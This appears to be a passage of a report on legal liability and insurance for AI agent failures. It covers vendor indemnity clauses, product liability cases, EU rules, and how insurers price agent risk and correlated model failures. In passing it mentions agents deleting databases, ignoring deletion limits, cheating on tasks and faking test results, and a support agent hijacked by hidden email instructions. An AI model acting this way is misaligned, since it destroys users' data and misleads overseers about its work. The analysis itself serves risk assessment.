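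### Customer changes that end an indemnity

The intellectual property indemnities are worth more than the rest of the contract because the caps generally do not apply to them. They also contain the closest equivalent in vendor contracts to an insurance policy's modification clause. The table shows how three kinds of change affect the protection for AI output.

| Vendor | Customer edits the output | Customer fine-tunes the model | Customer disables safety features |
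|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ends the protection | Protection can continue if the customer had the right to use its training files | Ends the protection if the feature was relevant |
| Anthropic | Removes protection to the extent that the claim arises from the edit | Probably the same, because fine-tuning changes the service | No separate term, but a breach of contract can remove protection |
| Google Cloud | Ends the protection | Protection continues for Google's own models if the customer had the right to use its data | Ends the protection |
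| Microsoft | Ends it if the customer knew, or should have known, that the edited output was likely to infringe | Protection can continue if the customer had the right to use its data | Ends it if the feature was a required safeguard |

A small difference in drafting can decide a claim. Anthropic's exclusion applies only "to the extent" that a claim arises from the customer's change. If a company corrects a spelling mistake in an AI-written article, and the author of an earlier article claims that a paragraph was copied, the correction should not trigger the exclusion. OpenAI's exclusion has no such limit, so its output indemnity does not apply where the customer modified the output or used it "in combination with" products from anyone else.

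Taken literally, OpenAI's wording would leave little protection for companies that build software on its models, because they nearly always combine the output with something else. A court might read it more narrowly to avoid that result. But a customer who wants certainty should ask for Anthropic's causal wording.

OpenAI's treatment of fine-tuning has become somewhat more favorable to customers. Its former *Business Terms* excluded claims arising from "fine-tuning, customization, or modification" by anyone other than OpenAI. The May 2025 agreement mentions only "modification", and the current output indemnity is written on the assumption that some customers will fine-tune, since it addresses whether they had the right to use their files. A separate indemnity for the service itself still excludes claims that arise from modifying the service, and OpenAI might argue that fine-tuning is a modification.

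### Microsoft's required safeguards

Microsoft has published the most detailed conditions. Its Customer Copyright Commitment promises to defend customers against copyright and similar claims over AI output. Customers that use a product with fixed safeguards, such as its ready-made Copilot assistants, don't have to configure anything. Customers that can change the safeguards, including those that build on Azure OpenAI, must meet the conditions in Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*:

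- The product needs a metaprompt, a standing instruction to the model, that directs it to avoid copyright infringement.
- The customer must test whether the product reproduces other people's content, fix any significant continuing problem, and keep a report of the results.
- A product for open-ended writing must block text that matches protected material. A product that generates code can either block matches or label them, but if it labels them, the customer must follow any licence the label cites.
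- Both kinds of product must also block "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around the model's rules.

A customer that asks Microsoft to defend it has to show that it met every relevant requirement. This is a heavier burden than under the usual insurance rule, where the insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies. The published conditions also contain no requirement that a missing safeguard contributed to the claim. Suppose a newspaper turns off the jailbreak filter because it slows down a writing tool, and the tool then reproduces part of a novel in response to a reporter's ordinary question. Microsoft could refuse to defend the newspaper even though nobody attempted a jailbreak.

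Customers can read Microsoft's requirements in advance and usually have six months to adopt a new one for an existing product, but requirements for a new service, feature or model can apply from launch. The commitment also leaves some claims uncovered even if the customer adopts every safeguard. TechTarget's *Microsoft Copilot Copyright Commitment explained* gives the example of an AI-generated logo that resembles someone else's trademark.

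Microsoft has shown that a vendor can make a valuable promise conditional on specific safety settings, but its promise covers copyright, not agents' actions. A deployer that met every condition would still receive nothing under it if an agent deleted a database.

### When US product liability law applies

Product liability law can make a developer liable to a victim with whom it has no contract. A person injured by a defective product can sue its maker, often without proving negligence. US courts have not settled whether AI software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a teenager's suicide to proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies, to the extent that the claims concerned defects in the app and not the ideas expressed in it.

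A deleted business database is a much harder case because of the economic loss rule. In most states, someone who suffers only financial harm from a defective product generally has to rely on a contract. Negligence claims face a similar limit. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles, local businesses sued the gas company for income they lost when residents moved away. California's Supreme Court rejected the claims in 2019 because the leak had not injured the businesses' owners or damaged their property.

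The rental businesses in the $2 million case would face the same objection if they sued the developer. They could argue that their booking data was property, but courts disagree on when lost data counts as property damage. They have a more direct claim against the deployer, whose contract promised them working software.

Product liability therefore matters most when an agent injures someone or damages physical property. If an agent controlling a boiler causes an explosion, an injured tenant has no contract with the developer that could limit the claim, and the economic loss rule does not apply. The developer would probably argue instead that the deployer had changed the system.

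### The hole in the safety gate

The leading New York case on altered products is *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980). Reed-Prentice made a plastic-moulding machine with a transparent safety gate, which kept the operator's hands away from the moulds while they were closing. A jewellery company bought one to mould beads onto a nylon cord. The closed gate got in the way of the cord, so the company cut a hole about 6 inches by 14 in the gate. Gerald Robinson, an employee, put his hand through the hole, and the machine crushed it.

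A jury found Reed-Prentice partly responsible, but New York's highest court dismissed the claim. It held that a manufacturer is not liable for a defective design or negligent manufacture when someone substantially alters a safe product after sale and the alteration causes the injury. A manufacturer has to design a product that is reasonably safe for its foreseeable uses, but it does not have to make abuse impossible.

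A developer could make the same argument about a deployer that removes an agent's approval step. Suppose the boiler agent originally had to get an engineer's approval before raising the pressure above a limit. The building's owner rewrites the software to skip that step, and the boiler explodes. If the approval step would have prevented the explosion, the case looks much like Robinson's.

The argument is weaker when the developer provides a way to remove the safeguard. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), a forklift's overhead guard was removable, and there was evidence that the manufacturer had deliberately designed the forklift to work without it. New York's highest court let the injured worker's claim go forward. Similarly, some coding agents have a setting that lets them run commands without asking. A user who turns it on is choosing an option the developer built in, so a court may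 treat it as part of the original design.

Fine-tuning falls between the two. The developer often sells the fine-tuning service and expects customers to use it, but does not know what data each customer will choose. Courts in many states ask whether the manufacturer could reasonably have foreseen the alteration, which would help a victim when the change was common. New York's rule is more favourable to manufacturers because foreseeability alone does not defeat the defence.

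### The duty to warn

New York's highest court limited the *Robinson* defence in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998). Luis Liriano, a 17-year-old who worked in a grocery store's meat department, lost his right hand and part of his forearm in a meat grinder. Hobart had sold the grinder with a guard, but someone had removed it, and the machine carried no warning against using it unguarded. Hobart knew that many customers removed the guards, and had started putting warnings on its grinders the year after it made this one.

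The alteration protected Hobart from a claim of defective design, but the court held that it did not automatically protect Hobart from a claim of failure to warn. A manufacturer may be unable to build a machine that no customer can alter, but it can often warn of a known danger at little cost. It may also have to warn after the sale, once it learns how people are misusing the product. It does not have to warn about obvious dangers.

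Hobart argued that everyone knows a meat grinder is dangerous. When the case returned to a federal appeals court, the judges answered that a warning can also tell a worker that a guard exists and that he should not use the machine without it. The jury had assigned 5% of the fault to Hobart and 95% to the store, and the court upheld the verdict against Hobart.

Developers of AI agents learn more about their customers' habits than Hobart could. The developer of a hosted agent may see how many customers turn off approvals, and it hears about deletions soon after they happen. If it knows that customers commonly give agents full access to live databases, a victim could argue that it should have warned those customers prominently. But the developer would have a good defense if the deployer had clicked past a clear warning on the setup screen. *Liriano* also involved a physical injury, and a failure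 to warn does not remove the economic loss rule.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 expressly defines software as a product, a question that US courts have not settled. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the EU's 1985 directive still applies to earlier ones. Member states have to write the new rules into national law. The rules don't cover free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

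The directive would not help anyone in the $2 million case. Only natural persons, or parties such as insurers that have taken over their rights, can claim. Covered damage includes death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that the person does not use exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that is not used for professional purposes.

A family could therefore have a claim if an agent deleted the only copies of its photographs, but a company could not claim for deleted booking records. The family would have no claim for lost data if it could restore the photographs from a backup at no cost. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Businesses with financial losses still depend on their contracts and on each country's general liability law.

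For the claims it does cover, the directive makes it difficult for a developer to blame an update. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product, but not if the defect comes from software updates within its control or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A court judging whether a product is defective must also consider any ability the product has to keep learning after release. A manufacturer cannot exclude or limit its liability to the injured person by contract, so a 12-month cap would have no effect.

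Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, then sells it or puts it into service, becomes liable as a manufacturer. Product safety law may define which modifications are substantial. If it doesn't, a modification is substantial when it both changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and creates a new hazard, changes the nature of a hazard or increases the risk.

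Suppose a company takes a general chatbot, fine-tunes it to recommend exercises after surgery, and sells it to patients. The new purpose brings a risk of physical injury that the chatbot's original developer may never have assessed, so the company could well become the manufacturer. It could still avoid liability by proving that the defect was in a part of the system it did not change. For example, if a patient is hurt because the original model misread a date, the developer might be liable instead.

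No court has ruled on the harder question of whether fine-tuning through a developer's own service happens outside the developer's control. The directive treats a modification as within a manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorises or consents to it. A patient could argue that a developer consents by selling the service and running the training. The developer would answer that offering a technical capability is not the same as approving every use of it, and the directive's introductory text partly supports that argument.

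### When a modifier becomes a provider under the AI Act

The EU AI Act is mainly a safety law and does not give victims a general right to compensation, but it still affects who pays. If a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, the Product Liability Directive lets a court presume that the product was defective. The AI Act specifies which company has to follow many of those rules.

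The Act puts most duties for "high-risk" AI, such as systems that screen job applicants, on the provider. A deployer can become the provider by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one that remains high-risk, or changing the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. A business that turns a general writing assistant into a tool for rejecting job applicants has changed the system's purpose in this way. A new instruction and a new use may be enough, even without fine-tuning.

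A modification to a high-risk system is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it in its safety assessment and the modification either affects compliance with the Act or changes the system's purpose. Changes the provider assessed in advance do not count, even if the system makes them by continuing to learn. The original provider usually has to cooperate with the new provider, but it does not have to hand over documentation if it clearly prohibited customers from turning its system into a high-risk one.

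The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and member states provisionally agreed on new dates. The duties would start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

Separate duties for companies that provide general-purpose models began in August 2025. The Commission's guidelines from July 2025 treat a company that modifies such a model as a new provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ calculations for the most powerful models and a third of 10²³ for others. Ordinary fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of the threshold amount.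 The threshold does not determine who provides a high-risk system, so a deployer could remain far below it and still become the provider of a hiring tool.

### The $2 million loss under a capped contract

Suppose the deployer in the $2 million case paid its AI vendor $60,000 over the previous 12 months. Their contract caps the vendor's liability at 12 months of fees and indemnifies the deployer only for intellectual property claims. Assume also that the deployer is legally responsible for its customers' full $1 million. The table compares an agent that the deployer left unmodified with one that it fine-tuned on its own maintenance records.

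| | Unmodified agent | Fine-tuned agent |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's indemnity | Pays nothing, because nobody alleges infringement | Pays nothing, for the same reason |
| Most the vendor can owe under the cap | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Vendor's likely defence | The deployer gave the agent too much access and kept no separate backup | The same, and the fine-tuning taught the agent to delete things |
| Loss left after the best likely result | $1.94 million | $1.94 million, but recovering anything is less likely |

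The deployer can recover at most 3% of the loss, and only if it proves a breach or negligence. Fine-tuning makes this harder to prove, but it can cost the deployer at most $60,000, which might be less than the cost of arbitration.

An insurer would recover no more from the vendor. Suppose the deployer's technology policy pays $900,000 of the customers' claims after a $100,000 deductible, and no policy covers the deployer's own $1 million loss. The deployer still has $1.1 million in uninsured losses. In a state that lets the deployer recover before its insurer, it could keep the whole $60,000, and the insurer would get nothing.

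Fine-tuning matters much more if the cap does not apply. Under OpenAI's May 2025 terms, that could happen if the deployer proved gross negligence, for example by showing that the vendor knew an update made agents ignore deletion limits and released it anyway. As much as $2 million would then be in dispute, less any damages the contract still excluded, and the vendor would have good reason to blame the fine-tuning. If the original model is still available, the deployer could run the same task on it many times in a copy of the system. If that model also deleted the database, the vendor's argument would be much weaker.

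If the $1 million claim came from a photographer alleging that the unmodified AI's images infringed copyright, instead of from the customers, the vendor's indemnity could cover all of it, because the cap would not apply. If the deployer had fine-tuned the AI, Google's terms could still protect it if it had the right to use its training data, while Anthropic's would exclude the claim to the extent that it arose from the deployer's changes.

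A deployer that wants similar protection against deletions has to negotiate for it, perhaps by asking for a separate, higher cap on liability for lost data. Large customers sometimes get such terms, but a customer that spends $60,000 a year and accepts the contract online probably will not, so it will have to insure the risk or limit what the agent can delete.

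## Pricing cover for agent failures

A deployer that can recover only $60,000 from its AI vendor may want to insure the rest of the risk. Whether it can do so at a reasonable price depends on how well an insurer can estimate the losses the agent is likely to cause. Insurers price cover for house fires and car crashes using decades of claims, but they have no comparable record for AI agents.

### How an insurer builds a premium

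Suppose a deployer's agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $500,000 loss that the policy covers in full. The insurer's expected cost is 2% of $500,000, or $10,000 a year, though the insurer would pay nothing in most years and $500,000 about once in 50 years.

The insurer adds a risk load, which compensates it for the chance that claims turn out worse than expected and for the capital it must hold in case they do. A 20% load brings the total to $12,000. The insurer also has expenses, such as brokers' commission and the salaries of underwriters and claims staff. If these take 35% of the premium, the $12,000 has to come from the remaining 65%:

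Premium = ($10,000 × 1.20) ÷ 0.65 = about $18,500

Under this formula, doubling either the chance of a loss or its size doubles the price. A $100,000 deductible would cut the premium to about $14,800. If the hypothetical $2 million deletion also had a 2% chance of happening, full cover would cost about $74,000 a year, more than the deployer in that example paid for the AI.

Safeguards can reduce the price too. If the deployer's hosting company delayed every deletion by 48 hours, as Railway now does, a mistaken deletion might cost only $50,000 to fix. The formula then gives a premium of about $1,850. The real price would fall less, because assessing a customer costs the insurer about the same whatever the size of the risk.

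### Too few claims and a changing risk

The 2% figure is the hardest input to estimate. Insurers have little claims history for losses caused by AI, which makes the risk hard to price, according to the August 2026 Reuters report on agents and cyber insurance, also published by Carrier Management (2026).

A small claims record can be very misleading. Suppose an insurer covers 200 deployers for a year and four of them, or 2%, file claims. By standard statistical methods, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.6% to 5%, so the correct premium for the $500,000 policy could be as low as $5,000 or as high as $46,000.

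A traditional actuarial rule treats a claim rate as fully reliable after 1,082 claims, enough to put the estimate within 5% of the true rate nine times out of ten. An insurer with 1,000 customers and 20 claims a year would need 54 years to collect that many. By then the early claims would be useless, because they would describe agents nobody still used. Trout and colleagues report that the length of tasks agents can complete on their own has been doubling roughly every four months. An agent may change several times during a one-year policy.

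Both the number and the size of losses are changing. Trout and colleagues built indexes of AI incidents and AI use, and found that between 2023 and 2025 incidents roughly doubled each year while use grew about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% in two years. But the worst incidents became more expensive. A refund policy invented by Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline about C$800, while Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, has sued Google over false statements by its AI search feature that allegedly cost Wolf River tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Trout and colleagues warn that their data is noisy and covers a short period. If the pattern is real, an insurer that relied on early incidents would overestimate how often agents fail and underestimate what a failure can cost.

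Some losses have already happened without producing useful data. Rosanes cites a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher in which one in five insurance professionals said their customers had suffered losses linked to AI. An underwriter could not calculate a claim rate from this figure because it counts insurance professionals, not customers with losses. James Li, an actuarial consultant at the insurer Amerisure, points out that agents leave thin audit trails and do not always behave the same way twice. Even after paying a claim, an insurer may not know what went wrong or how likely it is to happen again.

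Insurers also have to record claims so they can find the AI ones later. If a claims handler files a deletion like PocketOS's under "system failure", an actuary studying agents may never see it. Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, recommends that insurers give AI claims their own cause codes from the start, with separate codes for events such as hijacked agents and mistaken decisions. Trout and colleagues want insurers to pool their data but expect many to refuse, because private data gives them an advantage over competitors.

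Insurers can price cover even when they lack claims data. Trout and colleagues note that insurers priced nuclear power accurately by the 1970s with very little data. Zhu adds that cyber insurers began with imagined scenarios and estimates of exposure, long before they had a full claims history. Nuclear power is an imperfect precedent for AI agents, though, because reactors change slowly and an engineer can inspect the same design for decades.

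### Pricing permissions and usage

An underwriter with too few claims to base a price on can still ask what an agent can do. Zhu argues that an agent's permissions should count for more than the customer's revenue, which insurers often use to set business premiums. A large law firm whose agent can only search old files may be a smaller risk than a five-person company whose agent can delete production data or send payments. Zhu also recommends checking for approval steps, separate credentials for the agent, and a way to reverse its actions.

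Trout and colleagues suggest basing premiums partly on how much a customer uses AI, since use often jumps when a company moves from a trial to daily operation. Suppose an agent handles 100 invoices a day when the policy starts and 5,000 a day six months later. If the chance of a mistake per invoice stays the same, the insurer can expect to cover 50 times as many mistakes for the original premium. Car insurers solve a similar problem with devices that record how far and how well a customer drives. An AI insurer could get equivalent data from the model's developer if the customer agreed.

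An insurer that cannot tell careful customers from careless ones faces adverse selection, in which the riskiest customers are the most eager to buy. Suppose half of its customers have a 0.5% chance of a loss and half have a 3.5% chance. The average is 2%, so the insurer charges everyone $18,500. The careful customers' fair price is only about $4,600, and many of them decline. If only the careless customers stay, the insurer can expect to pay $17,500 in claims per customer but has only $12,000 of each premium to cover them.

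Underwriters may already be misjudging which customers are careful. Trout and colleagues report that nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in one survey believed their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses in a separate Deloitte survey said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different companies, and underwriters may have turned away the worst ones, but the difference is large enough to cast doubt on prices based on a questionnaire.

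### Whether model tests could set prices

Trout and colleagues propose using test scores, which they call "quasi-actuarial data", to make up for the missing claims data. Cyber insurers can similarly learn from hackers hired to probe a customer's defences.

Suppose that on a public test of how often agents cheat on their tasks, one model cheats in 1% of runs and another from the same developer cheats in 60%. An underwriter might want to use those scores to price cover.

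An insurer could not put these numbers directly into the premium formula, which would make a policy for the second model cost 60 times as much as one for the first. Cheating on a task is different from causing a loss. A coding agent that fakes a test result may waste an engineer's afternoon, and an agent that never cheats can still delete a database by mistake. To base premiums on the scores, an insurer would need evidence that customers whose agents cheat more also claim more, and nobody appears to have published any.

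An underwriter could still get some use from such results. If one developer's models scored so differently, a rating based only on the developer's name would be crude, and the insurer should ask which model the customer runs. A very high cheating rate might also justify a closer inspection or a requirement for human approval. An insurer could reasonably let such a score move the price by 10% or 20% at first, and give it more weight if later claims supported it.

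Testing the customer's own agent, with its actual permissions, would give better evidence than a general score for the model, but confirming that serious failures are rare takes a very large number of runs. Suppose an agent performs 10,000 tasks a year and the insurer wants to confirm that the chance of a serious loss is no more than 2% a year. The agent would have to fail no more than about once in 500,000 tasks, and showing this with 95% confidence would take about 1.5 million runs without a serious failure. After 1,000 runs without one, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 30 failures a year.

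Tests are better at identifying bad risks than at proving that a risk is good. They also become less useful when developers know that prices depend on them, because a developer can train a model to do well on a public test without making it safer in other settings. An insurer could reduce this problem by changing the test scenarios and keeping some private.

### The products on sale

Businesses can now buy policies that expressly cover AI failures, though Afroze, in *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*, describes this specialist cover as still in its early stages and not widely available. PYMNTS, citing The Information, reports that standalone AI liability policies from Munich Re, Armilla and several startups have limits of $2 million to $50 million. Annual premiums range from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars.

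The products differ mainly in what triggers payment. Munich Re's *aiSure* describes cover, first sold in 2018, for unexpected errors in a model's performance. One customer, Barker, uses AI to value luxury goods offered as loan collateral. Barker promises to pay the difference if a valuation is wrong, and Munich Re insures that promise. A version sold with the insurer Mosaic pays when performance misses an agreed threshold, so claims settle faster because nobody has to argue about negligence.

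This design works well for a system that makes thousands of similar decisions, such as a fraud detector, but less well for an agent's single disastrous action. An agent that completed 9,999 tasks correctly and deleted the database on the next one would have a success rate of 99.99%, above almost any threshold. Munich Re describes aiSure as suited to frequent, small losses. Munich Re's wider range also includes cover for lost revenue and legal damages caused by AI errors, so a deployer would need to check what triggers its own policy.

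Armilla's liability policy covers listed AI systems, measured against agreed targets, while AIUC combines insurance with an audit. AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, draws on frameworks from the US standards agency NIST and the EU AI Act, and adds safeguards for agents that an auditor can check (Fortune, 2025). The price depends partly on how safe the agent proves to be. A failed audit would give the insurer a reason to charge more or refuse cover, whereas a questionnaire might not have revealed the problem.

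HSB, part of Munich Re, sells small businesses an addition to their policy that covers lawsuits over injury, damage or advertising harm caused by their use of AI. Verisk's new exclusions remove cover for the same kinds of harm from general liability policies, so HSB's addition could restore what a shop or restaurant has lost. Testudo also sells cover to businesses whose other policies exclude AI.

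Chaucer, an insurer, and Armilla designed their joint product, Vanguard AI, for losses with several causes. It combines Chaucer's cyber and technology cover with Armilla's AI liability policy, and fixes in advance how they will divide a claim. Suppose hidden instructions in an email hijack a support agent, which then sends customers bad financial advice. A cyber insurer might call that an AI error, and an AI insurer might call it a cyberattack. If the insurers had already agreed to pay half each, the policyholder would not have to wait while they argued. Vanguard also has a separate limit for AI losses, so one AI claim does not use up the cyber cover. Zhu calls Vanguard the clearest public answer to such disputes, although it is more complicated to set up.

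The table compares the products, using the $2 million deletion as a test case. Few of these insurers advertise a standard limit. The last column is a prediction based on public descriptions rather than policy wording.

| Product | What makes it pay | Limit | Main underwriting evidence | Likely value after the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re aiSure | A model's performance errors | Unclear, because the cover is tailored | The model's measured performance | Possible, but poor if the trigger is an average success rate |
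| Armilla | Mistakes by a listed AI system | Up to $25 million in total and $5 million per model | Tests of the system against agreed targets | Good for the customers' claims |
| AIUC | Losses caused by an AI agent | Unclear | An audit against AIUC-1 and regular testing | Probably good for the customers' claims |
| Testudo | Claims over a business's use of AI | Unclear | Unclear | Possible for the customers' claims |
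| HSB | Lawsuits over injury, damage or advertising harm | Unclear | Unclear | Poor, because the loss was data and income |
| Chaucer and Armilla's Vanguard AI | A cyber event, a technology failure or an AI error | A separate limit for AI losses | Unclear, but probably both cyber controls and AI testing | Good for customers' claims, and possibly for the deployer's own loss |

Policies sold as "AI insurance" are not always interchangeable. Leung and colleagues found that Munich Re emphasises poor performance, Armilla emphasises invented answers and wider liability, and the cyber insurer Coalition emphasises deepfakes. A deployer worried about an agent deleting data might gain more from broadening the system failure cover in its cyber policy than from buying any of these products.

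### A thousand customers and one faulty model

The calculations so far have treated each customer separately. Insurance works best when losses are independent, because good and bad luck then roughly cancel out across many policies.

Suppose an insurer sells the $500,000 policy to 1,000 deployers, each with a 2% chance of a claim per year. If the failures are independent, about 20 deployers claim in a typical year and the insurer pays $10 million. Now suppose all 1,000 agents run on the same foundation model, and there is a 1% chance each year that a single fault in the model causes a loss for every deployer. This adds an average of ten claims a year. If ordinary failures are half as common as before, the total still averages about 20.

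| | Independent failures | Possible failure of a shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | 20 | 20 |
| Typical year | 20 claims, $10 million | 10 claims, $5 million |
| Once-in-a-century year | About 31 claims, $15.5 million | 1,000 claims, $500 million |

The insurer has the same expected cost in both cases, but the second could bankrupt it. After expenses, the 1,000 premiums leave $12 million a year for claims, so $500 million in claims in one year would use up more than 40 years of that money.

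To survive that year, the insurer would need about $488 million of capital beyond the $12 million. If its investors wanted an 8% annual return for putting that money at risk, the extra cost would be about $39,000 per customer. Replacing the 20% risk load with this cost would raise the premium from $18,500 to about $75,000. A large insurer could charge less, because the same capital could also support its hurricane and earthquake policies, which are unlikely to have disastrous losses in the same year.

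The insurer is unlikely to learn of the danger from its claims in time, because there is a 90% chance that the shared model runs for ten years without a general failure. In those years the insurer would see about ten claims a year and might conclude that the true risk was 1%. Competitors would see the same pattern, and the price could fall to about $9,200, half of what the insurer would need even before allowing for the extra capital.

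The example is extreme because a real fault would rarely hit every customer or cost each the full limit. But Trout and colleagues report that three companies provide the models for more than 80% of deployments. If the 1,000 deployers were split evenly among three models, each with its own 1% chance of a general failure, a bad year would cost about $167 million and come about three times as often. An insurer could limit its exposure by recording which model each customer uses and capping the number of customers it covers per model, although the three models might still share a cloud provider or a popular software tool.

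### Caps on shared losses and reinsurers' caution

A separate $100,000 limit for AI losses in each policy, which Zhu calls an AI aggregate, would cut the insurer's payout in the bad year from $500 million to $100 million. But it would also leave a customer with an ordinary $500,000 agent failure $400,000 short. The insurer could instead cap its total payout for any one model failure. With a $50 million cap, 1,000 equal claims would each receive $50,000. Customers would still be well insured against their own agents' mistakes, but not against a failure that hits everyone's agents at once.

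Trout and colleagues recommend that, for now, insurers exclude losses caused by failures of the model provider, much as Chubb excludes widespread incidents. To enforce such an exclusion, the insurer would need good enough logs to show that the model, rather than the customer's settings, was at fault.

Reinsurers, which insure insurers, can take part of the risk. In a quota share, the reinsurer takes a fixed proportion of the premiums and pays the same proportion of the claims. A 50% share would leave the insurer with $250 million of the bad year's claims. Under aggregate excess-of-loss cover, the reinsurer pays once the year's total claims pass a threshold. If it agreed to pay the $100 million above the first $20 million, the insurer would be protected in almost any ordinary year but would still owe $400 million in the bad one.

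Zhu expects reinsurers to rely on both kinds of cover while there is little claims data, as they have in cyber insurance. A quota share has an advantage when nobody is sure of the right price, because an insurer that underprices its policies loses its own money as well as the reinsurer's.

Reinsurers have good reason to be more cautious than insurers. A reinsurer that took half the risk from ten insurers like this one would owe $2.5 billion if all their customers used the same model and it failed. An insurer can spread its risk by selling more widely, but a reinsurer that already covers insurers around the world has fewer places to find customers whose agents won't fail together. Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* reports that concern about such losses had reached the top of the industry's risk models when AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American sought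 permission to exclude AI.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic can buy

Model developers face the same problem, because one fault could bring claims against a single company from thousands of customers and from victims who are not bound by its liability caps.

The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although one person familiar with the policy put the amount much lower. It also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered using investors' money to settle claims. Paying losses from a company's own funds is called self-insurance. Some companies do this through a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. A captive can make budgeting easier and can buy reinsurance, but by itself it does not transfer risk outside the group.

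Anthropic gave a more detailed warning when it filed on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) quotes the company's statement that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage". *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warned that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident. Companies list every serious risk in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits by investors. The warning is therefore weak evidence that a disaster is likely, but reasonable evidence that Anthropic cannot buy as much cover as it would like.

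Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's insurance has already failed to cover the full cost of a more ordinary loss than an AI disaster, its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The filing also disclosed uncapped indemnities to customers and rising costs for directors' and officers' insurance. That insurance becomes more important once a company has public shareholders, who can sue if an incident lowers the share price.

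金融界's *英媒称保险公司正准备应对因AI代理“失控”而引发的数百万美元索赔* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, describes insurers preparing for possible claims worth millions of dollars over agents that escape their developers' control. After incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, insurers and their lawyers began studying whether insurers would have to pay for any resulting lawsuits and damages. Some insurance executives feared that people would sue the leaders of AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and that insurers would have to pay under directors' and officers' policies. The summary does not report that any claims have been paid.

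The largest developers may not need much insurance for medium-sized losses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, so a $500 million judgment would cost it less than 0.4% of that. But he also estimates that it has committed about $800 billion to buying computing power, so much of that money is already allocated. Self-insurance works only while the company can pay, and a disaster large enough to strain its finances could also drive away its customers and investors. A startup that builds agents on Anthropic's models has no such reserves and needs insurance for much smaller losses.

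### Pools and state backstops

If private insurers cannot cover a very large AI loss, the remaining options are for developers to share it or a government to pay part of it. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to provide limited cover for disasters costing up to about $50 billion, and almost none above that. They suggest a mutual for the leading model developers, which is an insurer owned by the companies it covers.

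US nuclear operators have used a mutual insurer since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, but the model suits AI developers less well. The United States has more than 90 reactors but only a handful of leading AI developers, so a developers' mutual would have few members to share a loss. The nuclear operators were also mostly local utilities that didn't compete for the same customers. AI developers would have to share the details and costs of their accidents with their closest rivals.

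Trout and colleagues also suggest catastrophe bonds, whose investors receive interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. Hurricane bonds can use measurements such as wind speed to determine when investors must pay. AI failures have no obvious equivalent measurement, and a dispute over whether a model caused the damage could delay payment for years.

For the largest disasters, Trout and colleagues also want government backstops. One US precedent is the Price-Anderson Act, a 1957 law on nuclear accidents that requires each nuclear site to carry about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor's operator contributes to a shared fund, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Operators aren't liable beyond that amount, and Congress decides how to handle any remaining losses. An AI version might combine ordinary insurance,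 a fund paid for by developers, and government money above a fixed amount.

A government backstop for AI losses would need a clear rule for when the government pays. The US terrorism insurance programme, created after insurers withdrew cover following the September 11 attacks, applies only if the Treasury certifies an act of terrorism, which it has not done in more than two decades. An AI backstop would need a similar decision about whether thousands of losses came from one model failure, and victims could wait a long time for it.

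In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) raises the more basic objection that governments support vaccines and energy partly because they benefit the public, and it is less clear why taxpayers should insure a private company's technology that offers no such benefit. Tran also points out that AI harm can cross borders, while compensation schemes are usually national. If an American model disrupted hospitals in 30 countries, a US fund might compensate only the American ones.

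The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI and strict liability for some AI harms. Compulsory cover would reduce adverse selection, because careful companies could not opt out. But it would work only if insurers were willing to sell the policies, and one of the main reasons they might refuse is the risk that a model used by many policyholders fails. A backstop limited to losses from such failures could make compulsory insurance more practical.

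Many of the people recommending these measures would gain from a larger AI insurance market. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some people in the industry consider AIUC's warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products. That criticism is more convincing when applied to claims that ordinary agent mistakes are uninsurable, since existing technology policies can already cover many of them. Warnings about a shared failure are harder to dismiss, because the total loss depends on how many customers use the same model, regardless of who sells the insurance.

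The case for public money is strongest for correlated losses too large for private capital, and weak for losses such as an individual deployer's deleted database. A government that offered a backstop could still charge developers for it. Setting that charge would be at least as hard as pricing cover for a single agent, because the government would have to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened.

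## Judging whether these clauses make AI systems safer

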